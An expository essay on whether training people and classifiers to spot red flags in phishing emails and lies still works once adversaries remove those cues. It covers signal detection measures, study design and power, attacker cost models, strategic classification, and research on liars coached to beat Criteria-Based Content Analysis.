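# Does training on red flags still work when adversaries remove the red flags?

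## What cue-based training is and how to test whether it transfers

Cue-based training teaches a person or a machine to detect deception by looking for particular observable features. It is the usual way to prepare office staff for phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to get passwords, money or access. Interviewers similarly learn the signs of a false alibi, and engineers train software to pick out suspicious emails or, more recently, suspicious patterns in a language model's internal activity.

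Deceivers can also learn the features that cue-based training teaches, and stop showing them. Researchers can measure how much the training still helps after that, provided they distinguish between two failures that look alike. The first is that trainees never learned to spot the features. The second is that the training worked but did not transfer, because deceivers removed the features trainees had learned to spot. Better teaching might fix the first failure but not the second.

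### Cues and the spelling mistake

A cue is an observable feature that is more common in deceptive items than in honest ones, or the reverse. A red flag is a cue that points to deception, such as a spelling mistake in a phishing email. Neil, Dawkins and colleagues (2023) examined 59 real phishing emails that three American colleges and universities had posted as warnings, and found spelling or grammar errors in 50 of them (*Peering into the Phish Bowl*).

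That finding covers only half of the definition, because Neil and colleagues had no honest emails to compare. In the same collection, 54 of the 59 emails imitated some work or business process, more than had bad spelling, but most honest office mail presumably shares that feature. The researchers also point out that somebody had caught all of these emails. Well-written phishing may be missing because nobody noticed it.

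The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), a US standards agency manual for people who run phishing exercises, uses "cue" more loosely, for any property of an email that either alerts the reader or tempts the reader to click. It lists 23 cues, with spelling and grammar at the top. Identifying cues in the narrower sense used here requires figures for both phishing and honest mail. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (Winokur, Treiman and colleagues, 2026) provides some, based on 146 synthetic emails created for an imaginary company, 69 phishing and 77 honest. Urgent language appeared in 62.3% of the phishing emails and 10.4% of the honest ones, so it is a good cue. Attachments appeared in 27.5% of the phishing emails and 24.7% of the honest ones, so learning to distrust all attachments would barely help someone spot phishing, at least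 in this company's mail.

Winokur and colleagues used a typical form of this training. Thirty people clicked through nine red flags, each with a short explanation and an example email, and then took a seven-question quiz that showed them the right answers. Some researchers call this rule-based training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 field experiment by Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher that uses the term.

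Language models can get the same training. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) taught three models to name red flags from a list of nine before classifying an email. They report that only one model, Mistral, clearly benefited. Even that overstates the benefit, because Mistral's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.757 after this training, compared with 0.838 after ordinary training on the labels alone.

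An adversary is anyone who changes deceptive material to escape detection. In phishing, the adversary is the attacker, and attackers have visibly moved away from misspelled emails. In 2021, a postcard from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2021) still listed misspelling and poor grammar among the signs of phishing. A later CISA page, *Recognize and Report Phishing*, refers to bad spelling as a sign in the past tense, warns that with AI some phishing emails will have perfect spelling, and tells readers to look for the other signs.

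### Hit rates, false alarms and discrimination

Scoring a trainee requires both the hit rate, the share of deceptive items the trainee flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of honest items the trainee flags. The hit rate alone is nearly useless, since anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything.

Even the pair can mislead. Suppose that training lifts the hit rate from 60% to 80% while false alarms go from 20% to 40%. The trainees catch more phishing, but they have become no better at telling phishing from honest mail. They have become more suspicious of all mail. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to separate the two. Imagine that every email produces some amount of suspicion in the reader, and that the reader flags it when the suspicion passes a personal cut-off. Honest emails produce a bell curve of suspicion, and deceptive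 emails produce another, further to the right. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, counted in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, larger shares give positive numbers and smaller shares give negative ones. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell the two kinds apart. In the example above, d′ is 1.1 both before and after training because only the cut-off moved. The calculation assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they aren't, d′ changes with the cut-off.

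Changing people's cut-off, meaning their general readiness to treat emails as safe, can still be worthwhile. *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (Canfield and Fischhoff, 2018) estimated that this would bring greater net benefit than improving their ability to tell safe emails from unsafe ones. But the two changes are different, and shifting the cut-off doesn't require a list of cues.

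The simplest possible detector is a rule that flags every email with a spelling mistake. If mistakes occur in 60% of phishing emails and 5% of honest ones, those are the rule's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and its d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. (The thirty people in the study by Winokur and colleagues, who could use nine red flags and their own judgement, flagged 74.7% of phishing emails and 11.2% of honest ones, which also gives a d′ of about 1.9.) If attackers then start using a spell-checker and mistakes in phishing emails fall to 5%, the rule flags 5% of each kind and its d′ drops to zero. The organisation still has to deal with as many false alarms as before.

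Removing only some of the mistakes makes the cue less useful but doesn't eliminate it. If 30% of phishing emails still had a mistake, d′ would be 1.1. If attackers removed so many that only 1% had one, d′ would be negative, and clean spelling would become a weak sign of phishing.

Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for these is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hit rate against false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explains AUROC for medical images as the chance that a random diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a random healthy one. For deception, it is the chance that a random deceptive item gets a more suspicious score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures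 only ranking, so whoever deploys the detector still has to pick a cut-off, which can be badly wrong even when the ranking is good.

### Four tests of rising severity

"Does it transfer?" can mean at least four things, each harder on the training than the one before.

The easiest test uses new items from the same source as the training items. Detectors tend to pass it, sometimes because they can rely on remembering training items. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) examined a public collection of original emails and versions rewritten by language models. When they split it at random into training and test parts, 96% of the test emails had another version of the same email in the training part, so a detector could do well by remembering those versions.

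A tougher test takes items from a new source. Hakim and colleagues set the cut-offs of several trained detectors to flag 1% of the honest mail in older public collections, then ran the detectors on the newer one. There, the detectors flagged between 20.2% and 22.9% of honest mail. A hospital that receives 10,000 honest emails a day would get roughly 2,000 false alarms instead of the expected 100. The same detectors still separated phishing from honest mail well when their cut-offs were chosen on the new mail. The false alarms rose because the honest mail had changed, with no adversary involved. A failure on a new source is therefore weak evidence about what attackers can do. It may come from spurious features, which go with the label in one collection for reasons unrelated to deception.

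The next test removes the trained cues and changes nothing else. This tests the worry about red flags directly, but the stripped email is hard to write because it must still work as an attack. An email with no link, request or story is easy to clear of cues, but it would not trick anyone into acting. Winokur and colleagues ran a small part of this test more or less by accident. Grammar errors were one of their nine red flags, but few of their test emails contained any because the team wanted plausible office phishing. The emails contained as many of the other red flags as the design called for.

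The most severe test has the items rewritten by someone who knows the cues and can do more than delete them. Hakim and colleagues describe one trick against a detector that scores an email as a whole, which is to append harmless text until the suspicious part has little effect on the score. They countered it by scoring the email in pieces of about 500 characters and using the score of the most suspicious piece. A test that only deletes cues would not have revealed that weakness.

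Much of the published work on AI rewriting falls between the last two tests. A language model polishes the email and removes some cues in the process, but its instructions don't include what the detector looks for. In *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025), rephrasing the phishing emails lowered the accuracy of three simple classifiers by between 6.5 and 9 percentage points. But Hakim and colleagues found that rewriting did not lower the share of phishing emails that their trained detectors caught. The two studies used different detectors, emails and measures, so their results may not conflict much. Neither provides much evidence about a rewriter that has the list of cues.

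### The two-by-two design

All of these tests need an untrained comparison group. Winokur and colleagues did not have one, which was reasonable because they wanted to check their emails, not their lesson. Without that group, we cannot tell how much of the 74.7% hit rate came from the training and how much came from ability the participants already had.

The cleanest design crosses the two things that matter. Half of the people get the training and half do not; within each half, some judge emails with the cues present and others judge emails with the cues removed. Here are invented results, as the share of correct judgements on an even mix of phishing and honest mail:

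| | Cues present | Cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 50% |
| Trained | 80% | 52% |
| Gain from training | 20 points | 2 points |

The fraction of the training gain that survives is the gain with cues removed divided by the gain with cues present, here 2/20, or 10%. All four cells are necessary because the trained group's fall from 80% to 52% has two causes. Of those 28 points, 10 come from the emails getting harder for everybody, and only the other 18 come from failed transfer. Where a study records false alarms, the same subtraction is better done in d′, so that a general rise in suspicion is not counted as skill.

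The trouble is the number of people this takes. For comparing two groups in which each person makes one judgement, a standard approximation for the size of each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares correct, and 7.85 is the constant for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. A gain from 60% to 80% needs about 79 people per group. A gain from 50% to 52% needs about 9,800.

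A team that plans its study around the left column of the table, with 79 people per group, has about a 6% chance of detecting the two-point gain in the right column. If it observes exactly two points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +18, and the upper end would mean that 90% of the training gain had survived. The team will probably write that training had "no significant effect" once the cues were gone. That is true, but readers will take it to mean that the benefit vanished, which the data cannot show.

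Showing only that the gain shrank, from 20 points to 2, takes fewer people, about 218 in each of the four cells, or some 870 in all. That is a large sample for a laboratory study but quite possible online. Collecting many judgements from each person also helps, but less than the raw count suggests, because judgements by the same person resemble one another, as do judgements of the same email. Winokur and colleagues collected 4,380 judgements from thirty participants, and to account for these similarities their statistical model gave each person and each email a separate baseline.

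### The sceptical argument

The case against teaching red flags is often made in a sentence: attackers will just stop doing that. Spelled out, it has four premises.

1. Training makes people rely on the listed cues.
2. Adversaries learn the list.
3. Removing the cues is cheap.
4. Without the cues, detection falls back to its untrained level.

If all four hold, the training protects only until adversaries adapt. Each of the four is an empirical question, and may hold for some cues or kinds of attacker but not others.

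Winokur and colleagues found some evidence that people come to rely on the cues they are taught. They counted how many of six annotated features each email contained, including urgency, generic greetings and requests for personal information. Their lesson had covered all six. Each additional feature raised the odds that participants would catch a phishing email by about 46% and lowered the odds that they would clear a legitimate one by about 32%. Participants' judgments therefore followed the cues, but the study had no untrained group, so they may have relied on those cues before the lesson.

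Asking people which cues influenced them is not much help either. In *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, Nasser, Morrison and colleagues (2020) used a battery of tasks to divide 50 students into better and worse users of cues. The better users scored 54% on a phishing task and the others 46%, but the two groups did not differ significantly in which parts of an email they said had influenced them. The answer options were broad (sender, subject, link, text), and 50 people is a small sample for finding such differences.

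Adversaries can learn the cues from public lists, such as the CISA page and the NIST guide. They may not need to, because a general-purpose writing tool removes some cues without anyone intending it. The FBI warned in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) that criminals abroad use AI translation to limit the spelling and grammar errors in messages to American victims. With these tools, removing spelling mistakes takes almost no effort. But cues vary greatly in how hard they are for an attacker to give up, and a request for the victim's password may be the whole point of the email.

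The argument's weakest premise is that trainees fall back to the untrained level when the red flags are removed, and it could be wrong in either direction. Trainees may keep something that does not depend on the list of red flags, such as a habit of pausing before they click. Or they may do worse than untrained people if they have learned to treat an email without red flags as safe, which would appear as a negative surviving fraction in the two-by-two design. For machines, Hakim and colleagues provide limited evidence against the premise. They found that rewriting left hit rates intact, so their detectors had apparently learned something that a change of wording did not remove.

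### What a null result can mean

Suppose an organisation trains half of its staff, sends everyone a simulated phishing email a few months later, and finds that both halves click equally often. This result may not support the argument above, because the training may have produced no gain. Calculating the surviving fraction means dividing by the training gain, so the fraction is undefined if that gain was zero.

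Often, most of the people a lesson was meant for never received it. Embedded phishing training, a common format whose trials are covered in a later section, shows its lesson only to employees who click the link in a simulated phishing email, so careful employees in the "trained" group never see it. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of this format, therefore excludes everyone who never failed a test from its analysis. Including these people dilutes the measured effect. If a lesson raises performance from 60% to 80% but only a fifth of the group receives it, the group as a whole improves by 4 points, and detecting that takes about 2,300 people per group instead of the 79 needed if everyone received it.

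The test emails can also hide the effect of training. Steves, Greene and Theofanos warn in *A Phish Scale*, the research behind the NIST guide, that a low click rate may only mean that the test email was too easy, had little to do with most people's work, or resembled one the staff had already seen. If few people would have clicked without training, the test can show little benefit from it.

Researchers can distinguish these cases from a real failure of transfer by testing trained and untrained groups soon after the lesson on emails full of the trained cues, where learning should be easiest to see. If the trained group does no better even on these emails, the removal of red flags does not explain the null result. A quiz is a poor substitute for this test because someone can recite nine red flags and still not look for them in a busy inbox.

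## Choosing cues that an adversary cannot cheaply remove

If a lesson simply lists bad spelling and password requests together, trainees get no hint that one of these cues will probably outlast the other. Four questions help to rank candidate cues before anyone teaches them:

1. How well does the cue separate deceptive items from honest ones today?
2. What would it cost an adversary to remove it?
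3. Would the deception still work without it?
4. Can the judge check it?

Counting how often a cue appears in deceptive and honest items shows how well it distinguishes the two. The other answers depend on what the adversary could gain.

### When removal pays

Take an attacker who earns $100 from each successful phishing email. Emails with a certain red flag succeed 6% of the time, and the same emails without it succeed 10% of the time. An email is therefore worth $6 on average with the flag and $10 without it, so removing the flag is worth up to $4 a message. In general, removal pays when

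cost of removal per message < value of a success × rise in the success rate

A rewrite that costs 4 cents easily passes this test. Suppose the red flag is instead an unfamiliar sender address, and removing it requires taking over a real employee's account for $50. That pays only if a success is worth more than $50 / 0.04, or $1,250. Someone hoping to divert a $20,000 invoice payment would spend the $50, so a cue that holds up against mass phishing may fail against targeted fraud. The cost per message also depends on how many messages the attacker can send from the account. If one stolen account can send 100 emails before anybody closes it, the takeover costs 50 cents a message and pays even at $100 per success.

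Cues that are cheap to remove are very fragile under this rule. At $100 per success, a 4-cent rewrite pays for itself if it wins one extra victim in 2,500 messages, so attackers have a reason to fix their spelling even if hardly any recipients look for mistakes. When a cue is more expensive to remove, training can itself make removal worthwhile. An attacker gains nothing by removing a red flag that nobody looks for, but removing it becomes worth more once thousands of employees have learned to look for it.

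Some red flags also help the attacker. Suppose urgent wording makes 4 recipients in 100 too suspicious to respond but hurries 5 others into responding. Removing the urgency would lower the success rate by one percentage point, so the attacker will keep it even if editing the message takes no effort.

The removal rule comes from *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which models spam filtering. In the model, a spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that will get a message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than getting past the filter is worth. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer will not edit an email so heavily that it stops selling the product.

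The test used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. A standard filter, which weighs the evidence of each word separately, missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each message, the standard filter missed all 481. A second filter, which took into account how the spammer would disguise each message, missed only 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the standard filter missed 408 and the second missed 164. The test favored the second filter, because it was built with exact knowledge of which changes the spammer could make and how burdensome each one was, and the spammer did not anticipate it.

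### Cues that cost deceivers more than honest people

Strategic classification is the study of what happens when people change their features to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents could buy an attic full of unread books, and their children would be no better prepared.

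Hardt and colleagues model this as a game in which the judge publishes a rule and the people it affects then decide whether changing their features is worth it. They don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek say it is unrealistic to assume that attackers know a filter perfectly, but they also give efficient methods for learning enough about simple filters to evade them.

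Even if the books are a bad cue because they are cheap, being expensive is not quite enough to make a cue good. An older argument from economics shows why. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) asks when an employer can learn anything from a job applicant's education if education does not make the applicant more productive. Some workers produce 1 unit and others 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everybody else. Each unit of education, here called a year, costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, perhaps because they find studying easier.

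Suppose the employer asks for 1.5 years of education. The less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so they don't get it. The more productive workers would spend only 0.75 to earn 1 more, so they do. Education then separates the two groups perfectly, as it would for any requirement between 1 and 2 years. But if a year cost both groups 0.5, everyone would get the education and the employer would learn nothing from it.

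A cue is useful when it is much easier for honest senders to produce than for attackers. Correct spelling now does little to separate the two, because it takes either of them almost no effort. Sending a message from a colleague's real account is a better cue because it is easy for the colleague and hard for an attacker. Requiring a notarised letter with every email would stop most attackers, but it would also stop honest mail because the letter is a burden for every sender.

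Checking for fakes can make a feature more costly to fake than to earn. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models the expected cost of faking a feature as the cost of the fake plus the chance of detection times the loss if detected. In its example, a loan applicant can overstate some assets at a cost of 0.2 or earn a genuine credential at a cost of 0.6, and loses 2 if a fake is detected. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If the lender detects 40%, faking costs 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

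The same calculation applies to the phishing example. Suppose an attacker can gain the extra 4 percentage points by writing that a named manager has approved the payment. The claim costs nothing to type and brings in $4 a message. If one recipient in ten phones the manager, and each call costs the attacker a stolen account worth $50, the claim costs an average of $5 a message, more than it brings in. But if the attacker is using a free email address, losing it costs almost nothing, and the phone call protects only the person who makes it. The next section discusses checkable details in an alibi, which also get their value from the risk of a check.

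More checking is not always better, because some checks wrongly accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best amount of checking for everyone taken together is just enough to deter faking.

### Cues that the deception depends on

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming, which changes the judge's prediction but not the quality being predicted, from improvement, which changes both. Their example is a software company that prefers applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute in order to be hired also improve. If good programmers just happen to contribute more, an applicant can add contributions without gaining skill.

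An attacker who corrects the spelling of a phishing email is gaming the cue, because the email is still phishing. Other changes would end the deception. Hardt and colleagues give the example of spam meant to spread malware, which loses its purpose if the spammer removes the malicious link.

The features that a deception needs are often common in honest items too. Suppliers send invoices, and payroll departments ask for bank details. An invoice fraudster can hardly avoid asking for a payment, but the request is nearly useless as a cue because real suppliers make it too. "Asks for payment to a new account" is a better cue. It is hard to remove because the fraudster needs the money to go to an account that the real supplier doesn't control, and it is fairly rare in honest mail because suppliers seldom change banks.

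A cue that an adversary cannot easily remove may come late. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) describes scams as conversations in which the scammer builds trust first and gives the details of the receiving account only near the end. Someone who waits for the account number before becoming suspicious may already have trusted the sender for days.

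A simpler approach is to use only features that are causally tied to the outcome. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, prove that, under certain conditions, such a classifier can classify everyone correctly once people have enough resources to adapt, and that it stays accurate if they have more. When those conditions fail, leaving out the other features can discard useful information. The proof also assumes that people adapt by really improving, as when a borrower raises their income and can then repay the loan. Phishing attackers rarely become legitimate senders in response to a filter, so the result is more useful for lending than for phishing training.

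Sorting features into causal and non-causal also ignores how hard each one is to change. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a rule that uses only a non-causal feature still leads people to improve, because changing that feature while actually improving is easier than changing it alone. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, object that choosing features by theory assumes that the selected ones are impossible to manipulate and that all others take no effort. Most features fall somewhere in between, and researchers can measure how hard each one is to manipulate.

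### Putting prices on cues

Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded their phone use. They paid people to change particular habits, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts, and estimated from the responses what each change cost. Outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming, and simple habits were easier than complicated ones. Then they offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use resembled, for example, that of a high earner. Telling participants how the decision rule worked reduced the performance of standard rules by 23% on average, but reduced the performance of rules that accounted for the cost of manipulation by about 8%.

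The participants were ordinary phone users playing for small sums, so the percentages may not carry over to professional fraud, but the method could. A security team could ask some colleagues to play the attacker, have them remove one cue at a time from a set of simulated phishing emails, and record how much effort each removal took and whether people still clicked.

People who write rules for detecting computer intrusions already rank features this way, though by judgement instead of experiment. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid* (2026) is the latest release of a scoring method with five levels. The lowest level is for values that an attacker can change trivially, and the highest is for behaviour that no version of the attack can avoid. In one of the Center's examples, a rule looks for a program called adfind.exe that runs with certain commands, and an attacker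 can defeat it by renaming the file. If the rule looks instead for the original name stored inside the file, the attacker has to edit or rebuild the program, so the rule moves from level 1 to level 2.

The method has two other features worth copying. When a rule requires two features, it gets the score of the weaker one, because removing either is enough to escape. A lesson that tells people to report emails with both an unfamiliar address and bad spelling is therefore only as strong as the spelling cue. Telling people to report emails with either cue forces the attacker to remove both, but it produces more false alarms. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also scores how hard it is to manipulate the source of the data. In email, the sender writes the display name, but the recipient's mail server records whether the message passed its authentication checks, so the server's record is a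 better cue if employees can see it.

Applying the four questions to invoice fraud by email might produce the ranking below, from strongest cue to weakest. The urgency figures come from the synthetic emails of Winokur and colleagues, and the spelling figures are the invented ones used earlier. The other entries are rough judgements.

| Cue | Separates now? | Cost of removal | Does the fraud work without it? | Can the reader check it? |
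|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a new account | Fairly well | The whole payoff | Rarely | Yes, against past invoices |
| Address is not the supplier's usual one | Well | An account takeover | Yes | Yes, if the full address is visible |
| Urgent wording | Well (62.3% against 10.4%) | Cents, plus the victims whom pressure wins | Yes, perhaps less often | Yes, but honest people are sometimes in a hurry |
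| Spelling mistakes | Well (60% against 5%) | Cents at most | Yes | Yes |

Judged only by how well they separate phishing from honest mail today, spelling mistakes would be at or near the top.

### How a removed cue gives false reassurance

Adding a weak cue to the list can do harm, because trainees also draw conclusions from its absence.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 emails are phishing, and spelling mistakes appear in 60% of phishing emails and 5% of honest ones. Then 40 phishing emails and 855 honest ones have no mistakes, so an email with clean spelling has a 40/895 chance of being phishing, or about 4.5%, compared with 10% for the average email. A trainee who has learned these frequencies is right to find clean spelling somewhat reassuring.

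Now attackers start using spell-checkers, and the share of phishing emails with mistakes falls to 5%, the same as for honest emails. That leaves 95 phishing emails without mistakes alongside the same 855 honest ones, so the chance that an email without mistakes is phishing is 95/950, or 10%. The trainee still puts it at 4.5%. The trainee is also now too suspicious of misspelled emails, because the share of them that are phishing has fallen from 57% to 10%.

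This is one way trained people could do worse than untrained people. Suppose employees check any email they think has at least a 5% chance of being phishing. Someone who knows only the 10% base rate checks everything, while someone who has learned the old spelling statistics lets every correctly spelled email through, including 95 of the 100 phishing emails.

Real trainees don't do these calculations, and how strongly they react to a missing cue has to be measured. Participants in a study by Winokur and colleagues missed more phishing when it had fewer cues, which fits the worry but can't settle it without an untrained group for comparison. Trainers can tell people to be suspicious of spelling mistakes but not to trust an email just because it has none. This advice may be hard to follow, because anyone who checks an email for mistakes and finds none will probably trust it a little more.

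### Adversaries who keep their red flags

The removal rule assumes that adversaries know which cues matter and respond sensibly, but many don't. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries will often act suboptimally. Neil and colleagues collected phishing emails that somebody had caught, and most still had spelling or grammar errors, even though that cue was already well known.

A cue that is easy to remove can therefore stay useful for a while. If half of the phishing in the example comes from attackers who fix their spelling and half from attackers who don't, a misspelled email is still phishing about 42% of the time. A correctly spelled email is phishing 7.3% of the time, which is more than the 4.5% the trainee expects but less than the base rate.

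Cues that stop working can also become useful again. When Dalvi and colleagues let their filter and spammer respond to each other over many rounds, the innocent words that the spammer added became signs of spam. The spammer dropped them, they began to look innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. The two sides never settled on fixed strategies, so discarded cues are worth measuring again from time to time.

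Other adversaries may keep their red flags on purpose. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, examined a website's collection of emails promising a share of a fortune. Of these, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, although the country is notorious for this scam. Herley argues that sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long conversation that takes labour, so the scammer loses money on people who reply and later become suspicious. An absurd story puts these people off at the start and leaves the most gullible.

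This can reverse the removal rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million emails mentioning Nigeria bring 100 replies, and 10 of those people eventually pay $1,000 each. If each conversation costs $50, the scammer makes $10,000 − $5,000 = $5,000. A more believable story brings 1,000 replies and 15 payments, so the scammer loses $35,000. The 900 extra conversations bring in five more payments, or about $5.56 per conversation on average. The scammer does better by keeping the red flag as long as a conversation costs more than that.

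Herley's argument fits the emails well, but he infers it from a model and a count, without comparing what scammers earned with different stories. Some scammers may have copied emails that seemed to work for others. The argument also applies only where the adversary has to do a lot of work after the first response. An attacker who collects passwords on a fake login page does almost no extra work for each additional visitor, and so has little reason to turn anyone away.

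*How Vulnerable Are We To Scams* accepts that the filtering Herley describes, which deters all but the most gullible, probably still works for some types of fraud, but argues that more realistic and better targeted scams are replacing it. AI could speed this up by making conversations cheaper. At $1 a conversation, the believable story in the example earns $14,000 and the absurd one $9,900. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which examines whether language models will run an online marketplace scam, points out that AI conversations still cost money, so the scam needs very cheap computing, a high payoff, or conversations mostly with people who will pay.

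Satyam and colleagues identify another reason for scammers to screen their targets, even when conversations are nearly free. Defenders now use AI agents that pose as victims to learn which bank accounts a scammer uses and report them, so a scammer who mistakes an agent for a real victim can lose an account. In the paper's simulations, scamming becomes unprofitable once enough of the apparent victims are fake. But the simulated scammers screen during the conversation, by watching how the other side responds, so this risk gives them no reason to leave red flags in the first email.

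## What happens when liars are told the cues

Psychologists have tested whether cues still work when liars know them. They tell some liars what the judges look for and compare their lies with those of uninformed liars. Most of these studies concern accounts of past events, such as an alibi or a trip, and the liars are usually volunteers with a small reward at stake.

### How well people detect lies before liars adapt

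Without training, people detect lies only slightly better than chance. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time. They flagged 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths as lies, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. Participants in Winokur and colleagues' phishing study reached about 1.9, so these lies were much harder to spot than those phishing emails.

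Training people to detect lies helps a little. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained and untrained judges, and found that training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the studies that measured accuracy for lies and truths separately, the gain was 0.42 for lies and only 0.06 for truths. But training on signs of honesty improved accuracy only for truths. Some of the benefit may therefore come from people becoming more inclined to give whichever answer their training was about. Training on what people say worked better than training on gestures or tone of voice.

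Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, cites pooled figures with a similar result. Training raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55% but lowered it on truths from 58% to 56%. This is a tiny improvement in d′, from about 0.18 to 0.28.

Levine also doubts that most cues are worth teaching. Deception researchers usually express a cue's strength as d, the gap between the average lie and the average truth in standard deviations. A 1981 review put d for raised vocal pitch at 2.26. By 2003, with more studies to draw on, another review put it at 0.21. Among cues with at least ten studies behind them, one of the strongest in the 2003 review was a lack of detail, with a d of 0.30. If lies and truths both follow bell curves of equal width,

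AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a share. A d of 0.30 gives an AUROC of 0.58, not far above guessing.

A sign of lying in one group of speakers can be a sign of honesty in another. In a 2005 experiment that Levine recounts, one group of judges learned four cues that earlier research supported, and another learned four that it had found useless. Those taught the useless cues did best, those taught nothing came next, and those taught the supported cues did worst. In the test material, three of the four supported cues were signs of honesty. All the truths and lies came from only two speakers, so their personal habits could easily have decided the result. When the researchers taught cues that worked in the test material, accuracy was 58%, compared with 50% for no lesson and 56% for a lesson in useless cues.

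In the first of these results, the training failed to transfer, and no adversary was involved. The judges may have done worse because they had learned the lesson well.

### Coaching liars in Criteria-Based Content Analysis

Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) is a method for judging whether a transcript describes a real experience. Psychologists developed it for children's statements in sexual offence trials, and some also use it with adults. It has 19 criteria, including quoted conversation, unusual details, spontaneous corrections and admissions of forgetting. Each one that appears counts as evidence that the experience was real. Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues (2004) give two reasons why this should work in *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*. Liars would find some of these features hard to make up, and they would avoid others, such as admitting a poor memory, because they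 think these look bad.

To beat CBCA, a liar has to add signs of honesty rather than remove red flags. The rule for when removing a feature is worthwhile still applies, but with the difficulty of adding a feature in place of the difficulty of removing one. Some of the signs look very easy to add, such as claiming to have forgotten the colour of a coat.

In *The effect of informing liars about Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (CBCA), Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000) divided 45 people into three groups. One group watched a video and described it truthfully. The other two pretended to have seen it, using guidelines about its content, and one of these groups learned about CBCA first. The informed liars scored about as high on CBCA as the truth tellers and significantly higher than the uninformed liars. A British CBCA expert judged most of the informed liars truthful. Coaching clearly helped, though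 the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference between informed liars and truth tellers.

In *Will the truth come out?* (2002), Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues staged an event with children and undergraduates, and again found that liars who knew about CBCA scored higher on it than liars who did not. The 2004 study repeated this with 180 people aged six and over. Truth tellers played a board game with an experimenter while a visitor came in and wiped formulas off a blackboard. Liars had to claim the same thing had happened to them.

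Everybody in the 2004 study was told to give plenty of detail. Half also got heavier coaching, which took less than ten minutes. For all but the youngest children, it consisted of eight tips based on CBCA and a rehearsal with the experimenter, who prompted them for anything they had left out. Truth tellers averaged 6.50 points out of 15 and liars 5.80 without the heavier coaching, a significant difference, but the difference was no longer significant among those who received it.

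That doesn't show that the gap had closed, because the published averages imply it was still about 0.4 points, compared with 0.7 for lighter coaching. The test of whether coaching had narrowed the gap was not significant. This study also coached truth tellers, whose scores seem to have risen too. The 2000 study coached only liars, which may be closer to real life if liars prepare more than honest people do.

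The scoring made CBCA easier to fake. For most criteria, raters' totals recorded only whether a feature appeared, so one invented remark counted as much as five real ones. Even so, coaching made no difference to the six-to-eight-year-olds, who learned only three criteria. That is somewhat reassuring for the method's original use, although Vrij and colleagues note that longer coaching might work on young children.

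They also scored the interviews with Reality Monitoring, a method they had not taught to anyone. A statement earns points for mentioning sights, sounds, places and times, and another point if it contains no reasoning such as "because she was clever". Truth tellers outscored liars by 1.30 points out of 5 with lighter coaching and by 0.65 with heavier coaching, and both gaps were significant. Heavier coaching on one list of cues therefore halved the gap on another, probably because both lists reward detail.

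### Announcing a check

A CBCA assessor doesn't compare the statement with anything outside it. The verifiability approach moves closer to such a comparison by having the assessor count the details that somebody could check through an identifiable witness, a camera or a record such as a card payment. Liars want to sound detailed without giving anybody the means to expose them, so they should offer fewer of these details.

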